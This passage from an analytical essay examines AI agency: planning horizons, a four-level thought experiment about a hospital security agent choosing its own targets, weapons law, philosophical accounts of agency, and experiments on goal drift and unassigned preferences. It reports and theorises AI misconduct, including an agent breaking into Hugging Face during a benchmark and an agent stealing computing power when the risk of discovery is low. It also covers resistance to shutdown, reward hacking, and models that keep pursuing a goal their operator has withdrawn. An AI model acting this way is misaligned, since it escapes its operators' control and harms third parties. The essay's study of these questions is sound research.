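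Recovery from errors is especially hard to tell apart from accuracy. The agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a horizon of 69 steps. If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its horizon rises to 693 steps. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none has the same horizon. But the two would behave differently when blocked. An agent that has learned to work around its own errors may also work around a restriction that somebody imposed on purpose.

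Revising a plan may be the weaker skill at present. METR tested it indirectly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. METR estimated that people had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, and that above a budget of at most $3,300, money was better spent on a person than on any of the agents. Two of the leading human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The hard part of the contest is deciding which idea to try next, and carrying out each step correctly helps little if the idea is poor.

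Some planning happens outside the neural network. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that much of the recent growth in horizons probably came from code interpreters, checking tools and harnesses rather than from larger models. In a maze game set by ARC Prize, for example, GPT-6 Astra did part of its planning with a route-finding program it had written itself. METR's comparison gives Marcus less support, since moving Claude Opus 4.5 from one testing system to another changed its horizon only from 289 to 270 minutes. But both systems let the model use tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model would do without them. Which part of the system does the planning hardly matters to people affected by the whole system.

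### Evidence of planning inside models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line of verse around its final word, even though it produces one token at a time. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet and examined its internal activity at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. Patterns that represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The choice of last word influenced the words before it, which is planning in a plain sense, though only over a single line of verse.

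*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model received a grid of walls and open squares as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers recorded its internal activity before the first move and trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict the next ten moves from this activity. The probe predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its guesses about earlier moves to work out later ones.

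The probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%, using activity from before the model began its written reasoning. Random guessing among four directions would score 0.1% and 0.006%. But on an open grid, guessing between two directions, based only on the goal being up and to the right, would get five moves in a row right about 3% of the time. The result is therefore modest evidence of a plan more specific than a general heading. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right more often (66% compared with 42%) but got sequences of five or more moves right less often.

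Arghal and colleagues also could not show clearly that the model used the information they had decoded. Altering the activity in one layer of the network had no effect on the model's moves, which changed only when they altered every layer at once. The rhyming experiment gives much better evidence of cause, but for planning over a much shorter distance.

The model's behaviour on the grid gives some support to both views. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key in every trial, so it could pursue an intermediate goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key 17% of the time. Many of its errors came from planning sensibly with an inaccurate picture of the grid. The researchers used a second probe to reconstruct the model's internal map, and on average 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

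### Puzzles that reasoning models failed

The best-known sceptical result comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

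Critics replied that the test confused planning with copying out a long answer. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would get all 1,023 right only 36% of the time, and one that is 99% accurate would almost never do so. The reliability formula therefore predicts a collapse. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the longest answers ran into the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded on towers they had supposedly failed.

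The reply is persuasive about the Tower of Hanoi, especially because models failed to finish even when they were given the method, which is a failure of execution. But the puzzle is a textbook exercise, and a model may remember the program that solves it without being able to work it out. Lawsen's points also don't account for Apple's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a tower that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Reliability per move can explain this only if the river-crossing moves were much harder to get right, perhaps because the puzzle is less familiar or requires looking further ahead.

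The experiments suggest that planning appears before AGI. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, planned ahead over a line of verse, and a small open model fetched a key because it needed to open a door. Since then, the changes have been in how far ahead models plan and how well their plans hold up after a mistake, both of which can improve gradually.

### Long work without a clear test of success

An agent's ability to tell how well it is doing may matter more than the length of the task. In November 2026, METR added tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than its earlier ones. Kinniment and her co-authors' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially,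 but models were weaker wherever the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One explanation is how developers train reasoning models. They reward attempts that succeed, which is straightforward when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but much harder when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was good.

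Ordinary work is also less forgiving than METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses METR's admission that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate 80% horizons on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and by one estimate Naam cites, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Even so, an agent's benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long it could be left to work unsupervised.

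How much feedback a task gives, and whether it allows second attempts, affects which long plans would become dangerous first. Someone breaking into a computer network can tell quickly and clearly whether a command worked, and can often try again if it didn't. Trying to change a government's policy brings little feedback for months, and one badly worded letter may ruin the chance. An agent could therefore become capable of a long attack on computer systems well before it could manage a political scheme that would take a skilled person the same number of hours.

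## What does it mean for a system to select its own targets?

When an agent carries out a long attack, a person may have named the target, or the agent may have found it while working towards a result that a person asked for. In the second case, the agent has chosen its own target but not its own goal. People who worry about AGI sometimes treat choosing targets and choosing goals as the same thing.

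When a parish council asks a volunteer to raise money for a new church roof, the council has chosen the end. It can still let her decide whom to ask, which is a choice of targets, and whether to write or phone, which is a choice of means. Leaving both choices to her doesn't let her spend the money on something else.

The word "agent" adds to the confusion because, as *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) points out, law and economics use it differently from AI research. In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for another party, the principal, and serves that party's purposes. The volunteer is an agent in both senses, and so are most of the AI agents that companies now sell.

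### One security test at four levels

Suppose the head of security at a hospital uses an AI agent to test the hospital's defences. The agent can search the internet, run code and send messages. Its abilities stay the same, and only the instruction changes.

| Level | What the person supplies | What the agent chooses | What the person can't know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named server | The method | Which commands the agent will run and what they might break |
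| 2 | A class of servers, such as all those with an outdated mail program | The method and the individual machines | Which machines the agent will attack and who depends on them |
| 3 | An outcome, such as finding out whether an outsider could read patient records | The method, the machines and the kind of target | Whether the targets will be servers, staff or other companies |
| 4 | Nothing that calls for this outcome | Everything, including the outcome | That there will be an attack at all |

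At level 1, the head of security can check that the hospital owns the server, warn the staff who use it and schedule the test for a quiet hour. If the server crashes, she is responsible because she chose it, and the developer may share the blame if the agent used a needlessly destructive method. She has given up control of the individual steps, as she would with a human tester.

At level 2 she is responsible for a description, which can be wrong in ways she doesn't notice. For example, the outdated mail program might also run on a supplier's machine in the hospital's basement. But if she asks for a list of matching machines before the attack starts, she can predict most of what she otherwise couldn't.

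At level 3 nobody can write that list in advance, because the agent finds each target only after dealing with the one before. It might find the records server well defended, then discover that an outside laboratory holds copies of the records, then learn that one of the laboratory's technicians reuses an old password. It could end up reading a stranger's email, although the head of security had asked a question about her own hospital. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* describes a similar case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to score well on a security benchmark.

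She is still responsible for the request and for any limits she failed to set. But courts often ask whether a careful person could have foreseen the harm, and she could have foreseen only its general kind. She could forbid targets outside the hospital, which would protect the laboratory but not a nurse whose private phone holds a hospital password. She could also require her approval for each new target, which would let her foresee the particular harm but take up much of the time she hoped to save.

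At level 4, the agent finishes its report and then starts breaking into the regional electricity supplier, which no instruction called for, even on the broadest reading. The user made no decision about this outcome that anyone could judge, so the only decisions left to judge are those of the people who built the agent, trained it and kept it running.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offers a rule for deciding who is responsible in such cases, wherever the goal came from. He separates the mandate, a revocable authorisation to act for someone, from ownership, which means keeping the agent running and being able to shut it down. While a mandate is in force, the person who gave it answers for the agent's behaviour. If there is no mandate, the owner does. The hospital's mandate didn't cover anything like an attack on the electricity supplier, so the rule seems to make the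 owner responsible.

Ferreira also points out that the four levels omit the choice of whether to act, and when. An agent with a standing instruction to keep patient records safe has to decide each day whether anything it has noticed calls for action. Even with a fixed list of servers, a person who leaves the timing to the agent can foresee less of what will happen, because a test that is harmless on a Sunday could be dangerous during an emergency.

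### Target selection in the law of weapons

The US Department of Defense has already had to distinguish between these levels in its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the policy counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can pick its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override.

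A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to the ship an officer picked is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. An earlier Department of Defense text also addressed semi-autonomous weapons that might become autonomous. If one on an unmanned vehicle lost contact with its operator, it was not to select new targets by itself.

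The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same criterion. In its 2021 position, autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user doesn't choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, and may not know them.

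The ICRC is concerned because the laws of war require judgments about particular attacks. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who doesn't know what the weapon will hit, or when, can hardly make those judgments. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

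Both definitions place the line roughly between level 1 and level 2, long before a system chooses its own goals. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives at the source. The crew knows the area and the type of radar but not which radar the weapon will destroy. A system can therefore select a target with only a sensor and a description, even though people alone chose its purpose, which in the Harpy's case is to destroy air defences. CNAS (2021), a US defence think tank, describes such weapons as having a degree of self-governance after a person fires them. Landmines are simpler still, and the ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

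Neither definition comes from a treaty, and the Congressional Research Service says that states have not agreed on a definition for international use. Within the US military, though, most weapons that meet its definition need an extra review by senior officials before development and another before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping many of the old one's shortcomings and asked for limits on waivers of these reviews.

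The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace, so the directive would not cover the hospital's agent even if the US military ran it. An agent that picks which servers to attack does what the definition describes, but the directive's rules don't apply to it.

US policy on weapons may also be changing. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", applying the same criterion as the directive. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a longer version of the report in Formosa Deportiva, adds that a presidential memorandum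 in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Rival accounts of agency

Weapons law can avoid the question of whether a munition is really an agent, but philosophers have to address it, and they disagree about what counts as agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in a very broad sense, anything that causes a change acts on something else, so agency is nearly everywhere. The usual sense is much narrower and covers only intentional action.

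A 2026 essay in Social Europe gives a demanding definition of agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The essay restates an argument from an earlier paper, apparently *Can machines replace human workers?* (Fernandez Macias, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Fernandez Macias divides human work into an operational part, carrying out specified steps, and an agentic part, which includes judgment and adaptation. He argues that AI only simulates the agentic part, because a real agent could refuse and resist as a worker can. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that people set an AI system's "intentions" from outside and that any randomness in its output reflects a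 developer's design.

Refusal is a poor test of whether a system selects its own targets, because developers can build it in. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a guide robot designed to disobey a visually impaired user who tries to cross the road when a car is coming. The Social Europe essay argues that a person who obeys a bad order has to overcome something, such as their judgment or discomfort, whereas current AI systems have no ends of their own that an order could conflict with. On that view, the robot's refusal doesn't count because it isn't based on the robot's own ends. But an observer would then have to know whether a system has its own ends before using refusal as a test.

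People didn't invent all their goals either. Evolution gave them hunger, and their families and schools gave them many of their values. A defender of the demanding account could reply that adults can examine and reject what they inherited, but that changes the criterion from where a goal came from to whether its holder can reflect on it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less. He proposed that a system counts as having beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts its behaviour. He called treating a system this way the intentional stance. A chess player facing a computer does better by assuming that the program wants to win and knows the rules than by tracing its circuits, and this works whether or not the program chose to play chess.

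Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind turned a related idea into a test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). In their account, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse has learned to run left to reach some cheese. If someone moves the cheese to the right, and the mouse goes right after a chance to learn about the change, the cheese's location helps explain its behaviour. An ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt in this way. If it is connected to a cooler by mistake, it will keep turning the cooler on in a cold room.

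*Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats this kind of adaptation as the most important of three properties. The others are freedom, the range of available actions, and influence, how much effect those actions have. A language model has more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) also doesn't require mental states for agency, and it accepts that a system can have a good deal of agency while users still supply its initial goals.

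The hospital's agent at level 3 clearly counts as an agent by this standard. If the laboratory changes the technician's password, the agent looks for another way in, and if the head of security shows it proof that outsiders can read the records, it has no reason to continue. The test can't establish whether the agent deserves blame, or whether its goal came from a person.

In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One wishes he didn't have it, while the other has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Both take the drug, but Frankfurt considered only the first a person in the full sense, because he has desires about his own desires. He called the second a "wanton". An agent that cleverly follows a trail from the hospital to the laboratory but never assesses whether it should have that goal would resemble the wanton.

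Other writers require continuity over time. Ferreira lists five elements that must each be present at least in part: perception, intent, a way to weigh what matters, constraints, and feedback that revises the other four. He argues that a system can have a model, memory, tools and planning and still not be an agent in the stronger sense, because these parts may not be organised around any lasting commitment.

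*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a guessing game to show why continuity is hard to establish in a language model. A user asks the model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". This answer doesn't show that the model had 7 in mind all along. Suppose the user plays the game many times, with no randomness until the final answer. The model's internal state is then identical in every game up to that point, so if it answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, it had not chosen either number beforehand.

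The result counts less against continuity in agents than in bare models. If the harness saves the number to a file, the later answer depends on a choice that was actually made earlier. The whole agent may then have continuity even if the model alone lacks it.

These accounts are useful for different purposes. The laboratory needs to predict whether the agent will get round a new obstacle, which Dennett and Kenton address. Fernandez Macias's definition is more relevant to blame. The Social Europe essay warns that if people think of AI systems as real agents, they may excuse the companies that make and operate them. That worry is reasonable, but addressing it doesn't require denying that the systems are agents. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even though employees can refuse an order and have ends of their own.

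### How an assigned end leads to other goals

Even if people set all of an agent's final goals, it can acquire intermediate goals that nobody gave it. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 and in his later book *Superintelligence*. A system is more likely to achieve almost any final goal if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and keeps that goal unchanged. A system that plans well enough will discover this and pursue those things as intermediate goals, unless the drawbacks are too great. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off.

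Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system might have a trivial goal. In his best-known example, a system tasked with making paperclips converts everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, though it has no hostility towards anyone.

A simple calculation shows why agents with very different ends could share an intermediate goal. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among k others. If every ranking of the k + 1 outcomes is equally likely, the probability that the top-ranked outcome requires staying on is k/(k + 1), or 90% when k = 9. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021.

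The calculation assumes that ends are drawn at random and that the agent always finds the best plan. Developers don't choose ends at random, and they could train an agent to rank accepting shutdown highly. Real agents also plan imperfectly. So the argument shows that resistance to shutdown doesn't need a special explanation, but not how often it will occur in systems people actually train.

Whether an agent adopts an intermediate goal also depends on the risks of pursuing it. Suppose the hospital's agent has a 95% chance of completing its test. Taking over a university's computer would raise that to 96%, but the hospital will stop the test if anyone notices the theft. With a 5% risk of discovery, the overall chance of completing the test falls to about 91%, so the theft makes success less likely. With a 0.5% risk, the chance rises to about 95.5%. The theft improves the agent's chances whenever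 the risk of discovery is below about 1%. An agent that becomes better at hiding could therefore acquire a new intermediate goal while its final goal stays the same. Training the agent to treat theft itself as unacceptable would prevent this, but simply instructing it to complete the test would not.

Developers can't simply remove the capacity to form sub-goals, because agents need it to solve problems. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that the ability to identify and start on sub-goals both helps make agents intelligent and makes agency a distinctive source of risk.

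This also makes level 4 hard to recognise from outside. The hospital's agent might break into the electricity supplier because it has worked out that a power cut would unlock the door to the records room. To the supplier, that attack could look the same as one unrelated to any task the agent had been given.

### Whether danger depends on choosing ends

The Social Europe essay denies that today's systems have any real agency, yet it calls them potentially catastrophic and uses Bostrom's paperclip story to explain why. In that story a person supplies the final goal, so the disaster happens at level 3. Under both the strictest and the loosest definitions of agency, a system could cause a catastrophe without choosing its own final goal.

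The levels measure how much of the harm a person was in a position to foresee, not how large the harm is, so a system at a higher level is not always more dangerous. A navigation app is at level 3, since it receives a destination and picks the roads, but the worst it can usually do is send a driver the wrong way. The Harpy kills people at level 2, and a criminal who names a hospital's server as the target needs only a level 1 system.

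At Level 3, a person can no longer inspect the targets before the system starts, so the system needs different safeguards, such as restricting which networks an agent can reach or stopping it whenever it finds a new kind of target. This is a difference in kind in the sense that concerns regulators, even though people still set all of the system's ultimate goals.

At Level 4, a company would also lose the safeguard of screening requests and refusing harmful ones, because nobody would have made a request. A goal that the system originated might have no end point, whereas an assigned task usually does. This difference is limited, because some assigned tasks, such as "keep the records safe", have no end point either.

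Showing that a system had reached level 4 would also take unusually strong evidence. Shkolnikov compares a deceptive model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener ends up with a false belief, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. A model's objective can come from its instructions, a role it has been asked to play, or patterns in its training data. A researcher can remove the first two fairly easily, but training is much harder to rule out because it shaped almost everything the model does.

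## Do current models form goals of their own?

Researchers can look for a model's own goals by giving it a free choice, or by assigning it a goal and watching whether it keeps to it. Three results are easy to confuse. The model might work persistently at the assigned goal, be persuaded to switch to a different one, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it or suggested. Only the last would be a goal of its own. Experiments have found models doing the first two, but there is much less evidence of the third.

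### Choosing among six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions as a goal, then chooses two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills if the order matches a hidden recipe and stays empty otherwise. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player chooses freely for six blocks of 24 turns. The player then has to make every potion in a surprise test. People earned no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own choice.

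People played on a screen, while the five models received the rules and a record of earlier turns as text. Each model played 50 times. One of them, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate human choices. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI.

| Player | Correct recipe on free turns | Same potion as the turn before | Score on the six potions in the test |
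|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 93% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 94% | 19% |
| Centaur | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 93% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, online version | 27% | 84% | 18% |

GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one potion and then made it until the free turns ran out. Its median score on the test was 17%, which is what a player who knows one of the six recipes would get. People spread their choices much more widely. Molinaro and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 (ln 6) for one who picks all six equally often. People averaged 1.67 and GPT-5 averaged 0.12.

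Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured one potion, but in all 50 runs it was the first in the list, and the model rarely discovered how to make it. When the researchers renamed the potions as acrobatic moves without changing the game's structure, the model's success rate rose from 7% to 45%, though it still repeated its previous choice 96% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, moving between potions about as often as people did and learning nearly every recipe. GPT-5 succeeded more often when asked to reason step by step, but it also repeated its choices even more.

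In the follow-up, GPT-5.4 used a web browser to play the same online game as the people had. It often repeated both the potion and the ingredients, even when they had just failed, and in the median run it never made a potion on the free turns. This may reflect being stuck more than having a preference. Trouble reading the screen could also have contributed, which is one reason the main experiment used text.

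The game lists six options, so it can't show whether a model would think of another. The designers had already decided what could count as a goal, which makes the choice closer to the hospital agent's choice of which server to attack than to its decision to attack at all. The rules also suggest an aim, because they describe a game about creating potions and the player learns after each turn whether the flask filled. If the aim is to fill as many flasks as possible, the best plan is to find one easy recipe and repeat it. Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking", meaning that the model exploits a known way to get good feedback. But a player that doesn't get bored could equally be following a sensible reading of vague instructions.

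The explicit aim of a second game was to fill as many fishing nets as possible. Each net holds one kind of animal, and switching to another kind throws away the catch so far. People tend to keep a half-full net even after switching would have filled more nets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did this about as much as people, and GPT-5 did it more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. A player determined to score points would have switched, so researchers can't judge how hard a model pursues a goal from its persistence alone. They also need to know what it could have achieved.

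### How hard models pursue an assigned goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal. They calculate it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of the abilities it has. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5. A clumsy model that does its clumsy best scores 1, and a skilled model that doesn't bother scores less.

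The hard part is finding R*, which Everitt and colleagues estimated by testing each skill separately. In the tower task, a single measurement of a block is typically off by up to about 10%, so a careful builder measures each block several times. The researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers the model would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task.

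They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others with up to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Longer inputs did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below the height its measuring skill would have allowed.

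The models ranked in broadly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its output short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early could be pursuing the assigned goal weakly or a goal from its training strongly. A high score would not show that a model had any goal of its own, but it would still matter for safety, because an agent will use harmful means to reach an assigned goal only if it pursues that goal very hard.

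### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent can also start with its assigned goal and end up pursuing a different one, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, to assign it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They chose the stocks so that none served both goals. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score is the fall in the share of available money invested in stocks that served the assigned goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.2.

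All four models tested, which dated from 2024, drifted from their assigned goals. When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents told to cut emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The messages caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm, which developers train models to value. The models may have drifted further from profit because they already preferred lower emissions, but Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the messages against profit were more persuasive.

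In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions. This tests for an early form of what Arike and colleagues call intrinsification, in which an agent comes to treat an intermediate goal as an end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. When the researchers asked it at the end what its goal was, it usually named a goal other than the one they had assigned.

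Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with gibberish, drift grew with the number of gibberish replies. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their recent behaviour. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, an agent that keeps buying shares in polluting companies because its last 30 replies did so hasn't come to value profit. The fund's clients would lose out either way, but a developer would need a different remedy.

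*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, all of the newer models showed almost no drift from the profit goal over 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had mismanaged for 30 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, running without step-by-step reasoning, continued to drift. Reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading experiments. In one version, many models invested new money correctly but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

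Some of this drift came from confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt made clear that the stocks it already held counted as part of its budget. The results also depended on the setting. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift in a simulated emergency department, where the agents had orders to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to go by how ill the patients were. Many people would want an agent to drift from an instruction like that, so the value of resisting drift depends on the goal.

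It can also make an agent harder to correct. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt partway through, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. An agent that keeps pursuing a goal after its operator has withdrawn it would be dangerous in many jobs. But no message announced the change, and the models had 15 rounds of their own profit-seeking in context, so they may not have registered it. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal.

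Menon and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or 2025. The GPT-5.4 follow-up to the potion game is the only result here for a model released in 2026, so none of the drift results covers an agent like GPT-6 Astra.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

In the drift experiments, the researchers supplied both the original goal and the rival one. Better evidence of a goal that nobody assigned would be a preference that a model acquired in training without anyone intending it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim to have found a whole system of such preferences. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which the model would prefer. They then tried to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, that would account for all the choices. In their model, the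 probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x is one unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The numbers fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would be circular in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models' answers were circular in under 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose those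 values.

The main objection is that a model's answers may depend on the question's wording. Sclar and colleagues had already found that models are sensitive to trivial features of a prompt's format, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to choose the first potion listed is a clear example. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, in different phrasings, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

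These checks answer the objection for the overall ranking, but less well for close comparisons. A list that includes both a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact will produce a high correlation even if many preferences between closely ranked outcomes flip. The method also hides some effects of option order. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked option A would appear indifferent between the outcomes when it was actually responding to their position.

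The exchange rates between lives are less robust than the ranking of outcomes. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives in each country with the curve a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). If a change of wording raised one country's utility by a ln 10, the same amount as a tenfold increase in lives, the rate would change tenfold. When a is small, this could happen with hardly any effect on the ranking of the 500 outcomes. The finding that GPT-4o values lives unequally is therefore more reliable than the figure of ten to one.

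A stable preference isn't enough to make a goal, since a person can prefer sunshine to rain and do nothing about it. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested whether models act on their preferences by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but they were only answering the researchers' questions, not acting unprompted. The larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues find this worrying, but say it doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

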